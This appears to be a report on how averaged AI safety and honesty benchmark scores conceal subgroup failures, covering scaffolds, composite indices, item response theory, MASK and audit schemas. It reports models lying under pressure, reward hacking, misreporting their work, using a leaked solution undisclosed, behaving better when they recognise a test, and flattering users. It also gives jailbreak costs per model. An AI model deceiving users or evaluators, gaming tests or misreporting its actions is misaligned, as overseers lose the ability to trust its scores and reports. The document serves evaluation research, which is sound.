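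Some of the gaps come from faults in the test. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found notable translation problems in 11% of the 945 prompts they rated. One translator had turned a request about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it up. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in these prompt-specific gaps, but bad translations were especially common among the most extreme gaps. An auditor who looks only at the largest gaps will therefore find a disproportionate number of dataset errors.

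### Answer formats and scaffolds

Developers often embed a model in a scaffold, software that calls the model several times, splits up tasks or has one copy check another's work. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on 2,617 items in each of four set-ups: answering directly, through a loop of explicit reasoning steps, with a second copy acting as critic, and through "map-reduce", in which the model divides a task into parts, works on them separately and combines the results. The items came from tests of social bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user), and produced 62,808 scored responses.

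The pooled share of safe responses was 72.8% for direct answers, about 72% for both the reasoning loop and the critic, and 65.5% for map-reduce. The 7.3-point drop from direct answers to map-reduce is an average of very different changes. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the score fell from 83.1% to 63.6%, while the sycophancy and over-refusal scores improved. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 15.6 points overall and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15.1, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick gained slightly.

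Much of the drop was an artefact of the multiple-choice format. When the model split a task into parts, it usually left out the answer options. A version that passed the options along recovered between 40% and 89% of the loss. Gringras then gave five models 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. On BBQ, the social-bias test, the safe rate was 83.0% with options and 99.2% without. Many BBQ passages don't contain enough information to answer the question, and models gave that as their answer more often in the open-ended form. On TruthfulQA, the rate was 79.3% with options and 85.0% without. Within either format, map-reduce typically changed the result by less than two points.

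These results seem to conflict, because removing the options raised scores in the format experiment but lowered them under map-reduce. The likely reason is that the final answer under map-reduce still had to match one of the options, although the model had done most of the work without seeing them. If so, the 7.3-point drop is poor evidence that map-reduce makes models less safe in real use. The format experiment is more relevant to average scores. The five models' BBQ scores differed by up to 8.4 points with options and by at most 2.5 points without them, so a developer whose product gives open-ended answers would learn little from the multiple-choice ranking.

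### Composite indices

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026). The index combines five evaluations into one score. Four are versions of public tests: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The company developed the fifth to check whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques.

The index is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers. Without the second share, a model that refused everything would rank first. Artificial Analysis gives more weight to refusals, citing the seriousness of the harms.

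The weights in an average score can decide which model ranks higher. *FORTRESS* (2025), a test of risks to national security and public safety, pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless version. It scores models out of 100 for risk and for over-refusal, with lower scores better on both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.1 for risk and 21.8 for over-refusal, while OpenAI's o1 scored 21.7 and 5.2. A weighted average would rank o1 ahead of Claude unless risk received more than about 69% of the weight. Scale AI, which runs the FORTRESS leaderboard, avoids choosing weights by ranking models on risk and listing the over-refusal score beside it.

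An index's scores also depend on which topics its makers exclude. Artificial Analysis began with harms that almost everyone condemns, including help with cyberattacks, child abuse, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because the right response depends heavily on context. Those reasons are sensible, and the company calls this version a starting point. But privacy and impersonation was the weakest domain in Contreras's test, so a model can score well on the index and still behave poorly in that domain.

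The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, publishes a simpler index called the Risk Index. It averages six tests of dangerous behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100 (see its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*).

Gringras tried to measure whether four benchmarks are enough to support a composite index. He used a generalizability coefficient, which is near 1 if models keep the same order whichever benchmarks the tester picks, and near 0 if the order depends entirely on that choice. His estimate was 0.000, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.752. Gringras concludes that composite indices are untrustworthy for deployment decisions, but the interval includes fairly good reliability as well as none, so four benchmarks and six models were too few to tell.

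### Results by hazard

Some testers publish a separate result for each hazard. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 78 models, with 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas. The table gives three of its results for models from November 2026. For chemical and biological weapons, the figure is the chance that a single attempt gets past the model's safeguards. For reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task, it is the share of runs in which the model cheated.

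| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

All three columns put the models in the same order, so an average would rank them correctly, but it would obscure the size of the gaps. Gemini 4 Neon's rate was about twice GPT-6.2 Astra's for biological misuse and ten times as high for reward hacking. The average would also be hard to interpret, since a company that wants an agent to write code may care most about cheating, while a government may care most about weapons. Even the figures in the columns are averages. The reward hacking rate is a mean over 25 scenarios, and a model could cheat rarely in most of them and constantly in one.

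*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, reports how much an attacker would have to spend to get past the safeguards of four models reliably. FAR.AI counted an attack as successful if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding an attack that worked in every tested domain cost $58 for Grok 4.5, but finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Gemini 3.1 Pro also failed for less than $300. FAR.AI found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that one would cost more than $14,000. The costs are for an attacker with FAR.AI's tools, and FAR.AI warns that a good result does not certify a model as secure.

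The lower figure for Grok matters because an attacker can choose which domain to attack. If any harmful domain will do, the effort required depends on the weakest one, however strong the defenses are in the others. An average suits cases where users send a fairly stable mix of requests. The three-quarters threshold also leaves out some information, because an attack that works on half of the requests in a domain does not count, even if that half contains the most dangerous ones.

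### A measure of unevenness

Another approach is to keep the average and publish a second number that shows how well it represents the parts. *The Flaw of Averages* proposes one called HARMONY. Suppose a benchmark has k subdomains, where subdomain i makes up a share wᵢ of the items and the model's accuracy on it is aᵢ. The overall accuracy is μ = Σ wᵢaᵢ. Each subdomain then receives a mass

pᵢ = wᵢ exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²) / Σⱼ wⱼ exp(−((aⱼ − μ)/b)²),

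where b sets how quickly the mass shrinks as a subdomain's accuracy moves away from the average. HARMONY is the entropy of these masses, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

H = −(1/log k) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

It equals 1 when the subdomains have equal shares and equal accuracy. It falls when a few subdomains dominate the benchmark or when accuracy on many subdomains is far from the average. The paper's method finds the subdomains by grouping questions on which the model's predictions are similar, but the formula works with any set of labels.

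When the researchers trimmed overrepresented subdomains, accuracy often shifted significantly on PubMedQA, which covers medical research, but stayed comparatively stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The paper recommends publishing HARMONY alongside accuracy.

That advice makes sense for claims about broad competence, but HARMONY can change very little when a model fails on rare cases. Suppose three subdomains make up 50%, 49% and 1% of a test. If a model is 98% safe in all three, HARMONY is 0.68. If it fails every case in the smallest subdomain and stays at 98% in the others, the overall score drops to 97% and HARMONY drops only to 0.63, because each subdomain's mass is proportional to its share of the test. For rare, serious harms, the lowest subgroup score is more informative, provided the subgroup has enough cases.

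### One trait or several

Whether an average makes sense also depends on whether the tests measure the same thing. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, can help to answer this. An exam-taker has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker candidates. For a safety test, the model is the candidate and a safe response is a correct answer. The probability of one is

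P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

When a model's ability θ equals a prompt's difficulty b, the probability is 50%. A computer estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together from a large table of models and prompts.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), working with the UK AI Security Institute, applied item response theory to eight benchmarks and 192 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They estimated each model's ability separately for each benchmark, then used the 134 models with complete scores to look for common factors behind the eight abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three 77%.

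The researchers call the first factor refusal strictness. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench also tended to refuse more on SORRY-Bench (a correlation of 0.89) and to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. The second factor, truthfulness, was almost unrelated to strictness. The third, contextual harm, combined AdvBench with a health benchmark and had a correlation of 0.65 with strictness. The researchers say they cannot clearly decide between two and three factors, since one standard method supported only two.

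An unweighted average of the eight benchmarks would count refusal strictness several times, because several benchmarks measure it. A developer could raise the average by making a model refuse more requests of every kind, even though the model would become less useful. Evaluators should report such abilities separately and justify the weights in any combined score, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend.

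A single benchmark can measure more than one trait. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* applied multidimensional item response theory, which estimates several abilities at once, to 100 models and 16 benchmarks. It found two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning. In WildJailbreak, the harmful prompts were more closely related to safety and the harmless ones to reasoning. Scores on BBQ, which developers commonly treat as a safety test, mostly reflected reasoning. A model could therefore improve its BBQ score by getting better at tracking who did what in a passage, without any change in its reliance on stereotypes.

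Zhang and colleagues concluded that safety is mainly one-dimensional, which seems to differ from the UK study's finding. In MultiJail, the strongest factor was 7.4 times as large as the next. In their second dataset the ratio was 3.3, barely above their threshold of 3, so they call that result borderline. The two findings are compatible because MultiJail was designed to contain only harmful requests. It has no separate tests of truthfulness or over-refusal, so most of the differences between models come from how readily they refuse. The UK study also found that benchmarks agree closely on that narrower trait.

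The mean over many kinds of harmful request is therefore a reasonable way to rank models by their general tendency to refuse, but including truthfulness and over-refusal in that mean is much harder to justify. Even when a single ability explains all the results, failure rates can differ widely between subgroups. For example, a model with an ability of 2, tested on prompts with a discrimination of 1, fails on about 2% of prompts with a difficulty of −2 and 88% of those with a difficulty of 4. If the harder prompts make up 2% of the test and the easier ones make up the rest, the overall failure rate is only about 3.5%.

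Factor analysis detects differences between models, so a weakness that all models share may not appear as a factor. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed prompts on which every model had the same result, because such prompts cannot help compare models. However, a prompt that every model fails may be the most important one in the test for an auditor.

Their method for shortening tests carries a similar risk. They chose each prompt based on the model's earlier responses and could estimate the full score on several benchmarks from about ten prompts, which cut the cost of testing by 97% to 99%. The shorter test is useful for frequent checks during training, but ten prompts cannot cover dozens of kinds of harm, and an estimate of the average score conceals the same failures as the average itself.

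The same theory can sometimes help detect a model whose safety performance is uneven. In one experiment, researchers told each model to be extremely cautious only in its weakest harm category. This changed the models' estimated ability far less than telling them to be cautious on every prompt did. But a check for improbable response patterns flagged 90% of the single-category runs, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models. An auditor might use such a check to find a model that fails on prompts most others handle well, though it would miss a weakness that all the models share.

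### Rare conversations in real use

None of these benchmarks shows how often each kind of request occurs in deployment. Developers have that information but seldom publish it. One exception is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how often three kinds of conversation occur and describes an update to GPT-5 meant to improve its responses to them.

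| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Acceptable responses on a hard test, before and after | Estimated fall in poor responses in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% to 97% | 80% |

These small shares represent many people. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. Using that figure, the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculates that about 560,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 1.2 million have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The two groups overlap, so adding the numbers would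 count some people twice.

Failures on rare, serious cases would barely affect a model's score on a test based on a random sample of messages. Among 10,000 messages, about five would contain signs of suicidal thinking and one would contain signs of psychosis or mania. If the model handled all six badly, its overall failure rate would rise by 0.06 percentage points.

The estimates are uncertain because detecting rare events produces many false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 99% of messages that show psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of all others. If 100 messages in a million were real cases, it would find 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and warns that small changes in its method could alter the figures considerably. Judging the responses is also difficult, and the clinicians who rated them agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of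 the time.

OpenAI supplemented its data from real use with more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations in each category. These allow a much more precise comparison of the two versions of the model, but neither the failure rates nor the sizes of the improvements carry over to ordinary use. On the psychosis test, unacceptable responses fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, compared with an estimated 65% in real use. OpenAI published only the relative reductions for real conversations, so outsiders cannot work out how many of the 1.2 million people still received a poor response.

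## Honesty benchmarks

An honesty score can mix several kinds of behaviour as well as several kinds of case. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that the same false statement can have different causes. The model may lack good information and produce a plausible guess. It may have seen the negative evidence but agree with what the user seems to believe. Or it may be pursuing a goal that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. A grader that only compares the statement with the medical evidence will record the same failure whatever the cause.

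### What an honesty score can mix

Benchmarks presented as tests of honesty may measure any of five behaviours. A factual error is a false statement by a model that has no better information. Unsupported confidence means presenting a guess as knowledge. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. Lying under pressure means contradicting the model's answer in neutral conditions because the situation rewards a falsehood. A model misreports its own actions when, for example, it claims to have run a test that it never ran. The behaviours overlap, since a sycophantic answer may also be a lie, but they need different remedies. Improving a model's knowledge reduces factual errors but does not by itself prevent lies.

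Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, argue that developers often mistake tests of accuracy for tests of honesty. In the invented example below, two models answer the same 100 questions in a setting that rewards a false answer, such as writing a sales pitch. A model that doesn't know the answer gets it wrong by mistake, while a model that does know either tells the truth or lies.

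| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Does not know, makes a mistake | 40 | 20 |
| Knows, but lies | 18 | 32 |
| Knows, and tells the truth | 42 | 48 |
| Share of true answers | 42% | 48% |

The share of true answers rises by 6 points, but the number of lies also rises, from 18 to 32. The newer model knows more facts that it can lie about, and it lies about 40% of them instead of 30%. If it had still lied about 30%, it would have told 24 lies, and the share of true answers would have risen to 56%. A test that applied no pressure would show only the gain in knowledge, from 60% to 80%.

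### How MASK separates lies from mistakes

MASK, which stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, compares a model's statements under pressure with its own answers in neutral conditions. It has 1,500 examples, of which Ren and colleagues published 1,000 and held back 500 to check for overfitting to the public ones. Each example concerns a fact with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The test has four steps:

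1. The tester gives the model a pressure prompt, written by a person, in which a falsehood would be useful. It might ask for a press statement that would look better with a different figure. The prompt does not tell the model to lie or offer new evidence that could change its belief.
2. The tester asks about the same fact three times without pressure. For yes-or-no facts, two indirect questions check whether the model's related answers fit. If the answers are inconsistent, the tester records that the model has no belief.
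3. A judge model extracts the answer from each response, or marks it as unclear.
4. A program compares the answers. A statement that differs from the belief is a lie, and a belief that differs from the known answer is an inaccuracy.

Suppose the poverty rate was 11.4%. A model that believes it was 15% and states that figure under pressure is honest but inaccurate. If a model believes the correct figure but states 8%, it is lying, even though its belief is accurate.

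The pressure prompts fall into six types. Some push the model to deny widely known facts, to repeat a falsehood it has already told or to invent statistics. Others ask it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods or to write disinformation. In the sixth type, the system prompt gives the model private facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. Those examples need no belief questions, because the system prompt states the facts.

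Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Ren and colleagues avoid most of that dispute by defining a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently in neutral conditions. As a check, they labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automated result on 86.4%. They also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier responses had been honest. Its answers matched the benchmark's result in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or told the truth.

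### The 2025 results

Most of the models that Ren and colleagues tested lied often. The table shows six of them. "Neither" covers evasions, refusals and cases in which the model had no consistent belief.

| Model | Accurate beliefs | Honest | Lied | Neither | Lied at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 42.1% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 63.0% |
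| Grok 2 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 18.8% | 23.5% | 57.7% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.8% | 27.1% | 43.5% | 29.4% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.1% | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 44.9% |

The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored about 12 points higher on accuracy than the 8-billion-parameter version, but its rate of lying was also 20 points higher. This resembles the invented example, but most of the increase in lying came from the larger model giving clear answers more often. Counting only answers that were either lies or truthful, the share of lies rose only from 56% to 62%. The largest Llama lied much less than the 70-billion-parameter model, so size alone does not explain the difference.

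MASK's headline honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so it counts evasion and ignorance as honesty. Llama 3.1 8B (76.5%) therefore scores higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (73.4%), even though Claude told the truth under pressure two and a half times as often. A report that uses MASK should give separate shares for lies, truthful answers, and evasion or ignorance.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The correlation with honesty weakened when Ren and colleagues excluded examples on which a model had no belief, and disappeared when they also counted a lie in any of ten runs. The results are good evidence that larger models did not become more honest, but weaker evidence that they became less honest.

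When Ren and colleagues averaged over all the models, no type of pressure accounted for a disproportionate share of the lies. An individual model could still have a serious weakness to one type, because weaknesses to different types can balance out across models.

### Honesty by situation in 2026

Recent Claude models score much higher on MASK. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports an honesty score of 95.4%, equal to that of the best earlier Claude models. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, its share of correct answers was 70.2%, compared with about 46% for the previous best model. The large gain in knowledge came with no gain in honesty under pressure, although the honesty score was already so high that it had little room to improve.

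A model could score 95.4% overall and still lie on up to 28% of the prompts for one type of pressure, if the six types were equally common. In 2025, the automated judge disagreed with people on 14% of examples. A judge with that much disagreement would be too unreliable to establish a failure rate of 4.6%, though newer judges may be better.

A system card is a developer's published report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives separate honesty results for several situations.

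| Situation | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|
| About 4,100 simulated investigations | Somewhat more honest than earlier models |
| Factual questions without web search | Net score of 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5 but within the margin of error |
| Pressure to contradict its own beliefs (MASK, 904 prompts) | Less honest than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview |
| Coding tasks with a leaked solution | Used the solution without telling the user in 70.1% of cases |
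| Reports on its own work during training | Contradicted what it had done in 0.18% of episodes |

A reader who saw only the simulated investigations would conclude that honesty had improved. Anthropic traces the fall in the MASK score to one source of pressure, system prompts that ask for false claims. The model wrote, for instance, that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its written reasoning, the model recognised that the claims were false but judged the request "low-harm". That judgment may be right about the pyramids, but the model's honesty then depends on its own estimate of the harm, which could be wrong in a more serious case.

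The factual score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and gives nothing for declining to answer. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. The score combines both changes, so a model with 60 correct and 10 wrong answers out of 100 ties with one that has 70 correct and 20 wrong, although the second makes twice as many false statements.

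The last two rows both concern how the model describes its own work, but they measure different failures. The 0.18% comes from a classifier that was run on a wide range of training tasks and flags only clear contradictions. Every task in the coding test contains a leaked solution, and a model fails if it uses the solution without saying so. A model that seldom makes false statements about its work can still often leave out something the user would want to know. The coding test was small, and Mythos 5.1's rate did not differ significantly from those of three other Claude models, so the result is better evidence of a general problem than of a change in this model.

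Scores from the simulated investigations are averages over a mix of scenarios that Anthropic chose. A judge model scores nearly every transcript for nearly every kind of misbehaviour, including kinds unlikely to arise in that scenario. Anthropic therefore warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, and that they give too little weight to misbehaviour in languages other than English.

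### Sycophancy

Sycophancy had the lowest safe rate of the properties tested in ScaffoldSafety, Gringras's study of answer formats and scaffolds. Gringras gave six models 500 questions in which a user's description hints at the answer the user would like. When the models answered directly, they resisted the hint 29.2% of the time. The safe rates for social bias, truthfulness and over-refusal were between 71.0% and 86.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted most often (49.0%) and Gemini 3 Pro least often (6.0%), although Gemini had the second-highest overall safe rate of the six.

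The multiple-choice format probably exaggerates the problem, because it offers the model the agreeable answer as an option. In a separate comparison, the safe rate was 19.6 points higher when models answered in their own words. Adding that difference to sycophancy's 29.2% would still leave it well below the other properties.

The average also conceals opposite changes in individual models. Map-reduce, the scaffold that splits a task into parts, raised the average rate of resistance by 2.5 points. But Opus 4.6's rate fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. A developer who relied on the average would expect map-reduce to make Opus slightly less sycophantic, but it made Opus much more sycophantic.

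### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Sycophancy may do little harm when a model agrees with a user's opinions in a multiple-choice test, but it is more serious when the user is upset or considering a rash decision. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, had noticed a problem by Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

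According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in most of the company's tests. Results were generally good on its standard evaluations, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI had also given the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use. Results including ratings, direct preferences and usage patterns suggested that people liked it.

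None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree too readily with ordinary users. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also included high-stakes questions about suicide and health.

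Before the launch, some expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. Within two days of the launch, user feedback and internal monitoring made the problem clear.

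The A/B test measured users' approval, which the training had also rewarded. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and it believes the combined changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. People often like agreement, so training on their approval can make a model more sycophantic, and the model can then score better on a test of their approval. A larger A/B test would have measured the same preference more precisely without revealing the harm.

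OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account gives the rate of sycophantic responses or compares types of conversation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the failures were concentrated among vulnerable users. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let such problems block a launch, even when A/B results are good.

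### Who is being deceived

Honesty tests also differ in whom the model might deceive. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks for deception, a term they apply to any output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs, whether or not the model has a goal. They found that 38 test deception of users, eight of evaluators, and three of developers or training processes.

Honesty towards the neglected audiences, such as evaluators and the training process, matters most for oversight because other safety results depend on it. If a model misleads a user, an evaluator may still detect the problem and a developer may correct it. But a model that behaves better when it recognises a test can inflate every other score, including its score for honesty towards users. A model that deceives the training process might appear to accept a correction, then return to its old behaviour after deployment.

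The survey does not show that developers should test less for harm to users' interests. Deception of users already does harm, for example when lawyers cite court cases that a chatbot invented. The number of benchmarks is only a rough guide to the amount of testing, because developers run private tests and one good benchmark can be as useful as several poor ones.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on about 10% of runs in a benchmark of tasks that offer a shortcut, with most of the cheating in two of the environments. The model described its work so convincingly that peralice at first took the grader's warnings for false alarms. A closer look at the code showed that the model had misstated the numbers it used, in ways that changed what its solutions did.

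In another test, peralice added a line telling the model it was in a benchmark. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The test used a single environment with an obvious temptation to cheat, and peralice calls the work tentative. Still, a drop as large as Fable 5.2's would make an ordinary benchmark a poor guide to how that model behaves when nothing suggests it is being tested.

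Anthropic uses tools that translate a model's internal activity into text to check whether the model suspects it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema reports that these tools linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures don't measure deception, because a model might make the same choice in real use or only mention its suspicion. cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing little about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, readers cannot tell how much of a good audit score would hold in deployment.

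## Listing the subgroups before testing

A tester who suspects that an average score hides a serious weakness can decide before testing which kinds of case to report separately. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this schema completion. An author adds the missing subgroups to the dataset's schema, annotators label the test cases to match, and the tester calculates a result for each subgroup. Because the list is made before testing, nobody can choose subgroups based on their results.

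### From definitions to failure rates

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that in medicine, a professional body could agree on subgroup definitions, so that developers would know what to report and could design their models accordingly. A schema for a chat assistant needs input from clinicians, who know which mistakes are dangerous; native speakers, who know how people talk about a subject in their language; support staff, who know what users complain about; and engineers, who know what the training data lacked.

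Each label needs a written definition and rulings on borderline cases. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules for a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit that runs industry-wide AI tests. Annotators judge the response and use the prompt only as context. They let a character in a story say things that the system may not say in its own voice, and they presume good intent when the content is truly ambiguous. The last rule suits a benchmark of harmful requests, but not labeling signs of suicidal thinking, because ambiguous remarks are often the important ones there.

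Annotators should label the prompts before they see any responses. An annotator who has just read a terrible answer may judge the prompt more dangerous than they otherwise would, which would inflate the failure rate of the dangerous subgroup.

At least two people should label the same sample independently, so that the tester can measure how well they agree. The share of cases on which they agree is misleading for rare subgroups, because two people who almost always answer "no" will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

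κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two annotators read 200 conversations, and each marks 20 as containing an indirect sign of suicidal intent. They agree on 180 of the 200, or 90%. If each marked a tenth of the conversations at random, they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%, so kappa is only 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. In fact, they both marked just 10 of the 30 conversations that either of them marked. A failure rate for this subgroup would depend heavily on whose labels the tester used.

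Three people judged each response in the data used to train AILuminate's automated graders, and the majority view became the label. That label doesn't show whether the vote was unanimous or 2–1, so testers should publish the splits too. Even unanimous labels can be wrong, because three people can all miss the same sign. MLCommons asked psychiatrists at Stanford to re-examine responses about self-harm because ordinary annotators might miss some of the unacceptable ones. The finer labels in the X-ray studies came from one radiologist, so those studies could not measure agreement.

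For each subgroup, the tester then reports the number of cases, the number of failures and the failure rate. The tester should also recalculate the rate without the cases whose labels were disputed. If the rate changes much, the definition needs revising before anyone draws conclusions about the model.

### The medical algorithmic audit

Schema completion doesn't include a way to identify which subgroups to add. In *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022), Liu, Glocker and colleagues describe a wider, five-stage procedure that does. They adapted it from Raji and colleagues' general framework for audits inside technology companies.

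1. **Scoping.** The auditor writes down what the system is for, how it should improve patients' health, and which outcomes must never happen.
2. **Mapping.** The auditor traces how data reach the system and what people do with its output, identifies who can help with the audit, and lists what could go wrong.
3. **Collecting artefacts.** These include the test data, a description of the training data, earlier evaluations, and the model itself or a way to query it.
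4. **Testing.** The auditor reviews known errors, measures performance on subgroups, and tries inputs designed to make the system fail.
5. **Reflection.** The auditor compares the results with the intended use and recommends what to change. The options run from retraining the model to human oversight, limits on its use, or withdrawal.

Deciding what an audit should cover is harder for a chat assistant than for a fracture detector. A chat assistant's developer may say it is not a substitute for therapy, but people will confide in it anyway. Liu and colleagues treat a mismatch between intended and actual use as a reason for targeted tests. By that standard, the audit of any general-purpose assistant should cover self-harm, regardless of the terms of service.

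Outsiders can do much of this work. Liu and colleagues think an auditor who can submit new cases and see the outputs gets most of the benefit that access to the model's code and parameters would give. They also give the training data low priority, because errors on those data often have little to do with errors in use.

Subgroup testing starts with facts the dataset already records, such as age, sex and hospital. Liu and colleagues recommend then adding subgroups specific to the task, which usually have no labels yet. For example, steroid creams often make an infected rash worse, so a skin model's accuracy on infections should be reported separately even if the model does well on rashes in general. These labels take time and money to produce, and the auditor can use the list of possible failures from the mapping stage to help decide which ones to collect.

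### Failure mode and effects analysis

That list comes from failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers use to anticipate faults. A team breaks a process into steps and asks what could go wrong at each one, why, what the consequence would be, and what would catch the problem in time. The team then scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number.

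Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with an audit of a hip-fracture detector. Severity ranged from 1 (no intervention needed) to 4 (could cause injury or death), and occurrence ranged from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). The auditor left out detection because hardly any of the failures would have been easy to catch, so their detection scores would have been much the same.

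The number only ranks risks against each other. Liu and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of safety or using it to set a threshold below which a risk is acceptable. They also acknowledge that the method has problems with reproducibility and completeness.

Another drawback of multiplying the scores is that it can hide the rare, serious failures this audit is meant to find. On the hip scales, a death once in six months scores 4 × 1 = 4, the same as a trivial nuisance several times a day (1 × 4 = 4). Sorting by severity first, and using the other scores only to order failures of equal severity, avoids this problem.

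### A schema for conversations about self-harm

AILuminate's definition of self-harm covers suicide, self-injury and disordered eating, and these form the first axis of a schema. An auditor might reasonably choose the other four axes below, each of which could have more values.

| Axis | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Harm type | Suicide; self-injury; disordered eating | 3 |
| Language | Ten languages, from English to Swahili | 10 |
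| Conversation length | One message; up to ten messages; more than ten | 3 |
| User age | Says they are under 18; says they are an adult; doesn't say | 3 |
| Directness | Asks for harmful information; states an intention; hints at one; presents the request as fiction or research | 4 |

Crossing all five axes gives 3 × 10 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 1,080 combinations. AILuminate's official test has 1,000 prompts on self-harm, which is unusually many but still less than one per combination. If an auditor drew 1,000 cases at random, with every combination equally likely, about 430 combinations would have no cases. Adding another axis with two values, such as whether the user is worried about themselves or a friend, would double the number of combinations to 2,160.

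An auditor can also leave some axes open, for instance by grouping all conversations in Swahili about suicide. If axis j has mⱼ values, the number of subgroups that fix at least one axis is

(m₁ + 1)(m₂ + 1)…(mₖ + 1) − 1,

because each axis can take any of its values or stay open, and leaving all of them open gives the whole test. Here that comes to 4 × 11 × 4 × 4 × 5 − 1 = 3,519. Only 23 of these fix a single axis, and another 193 fix two.

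### Choosing a few combinations

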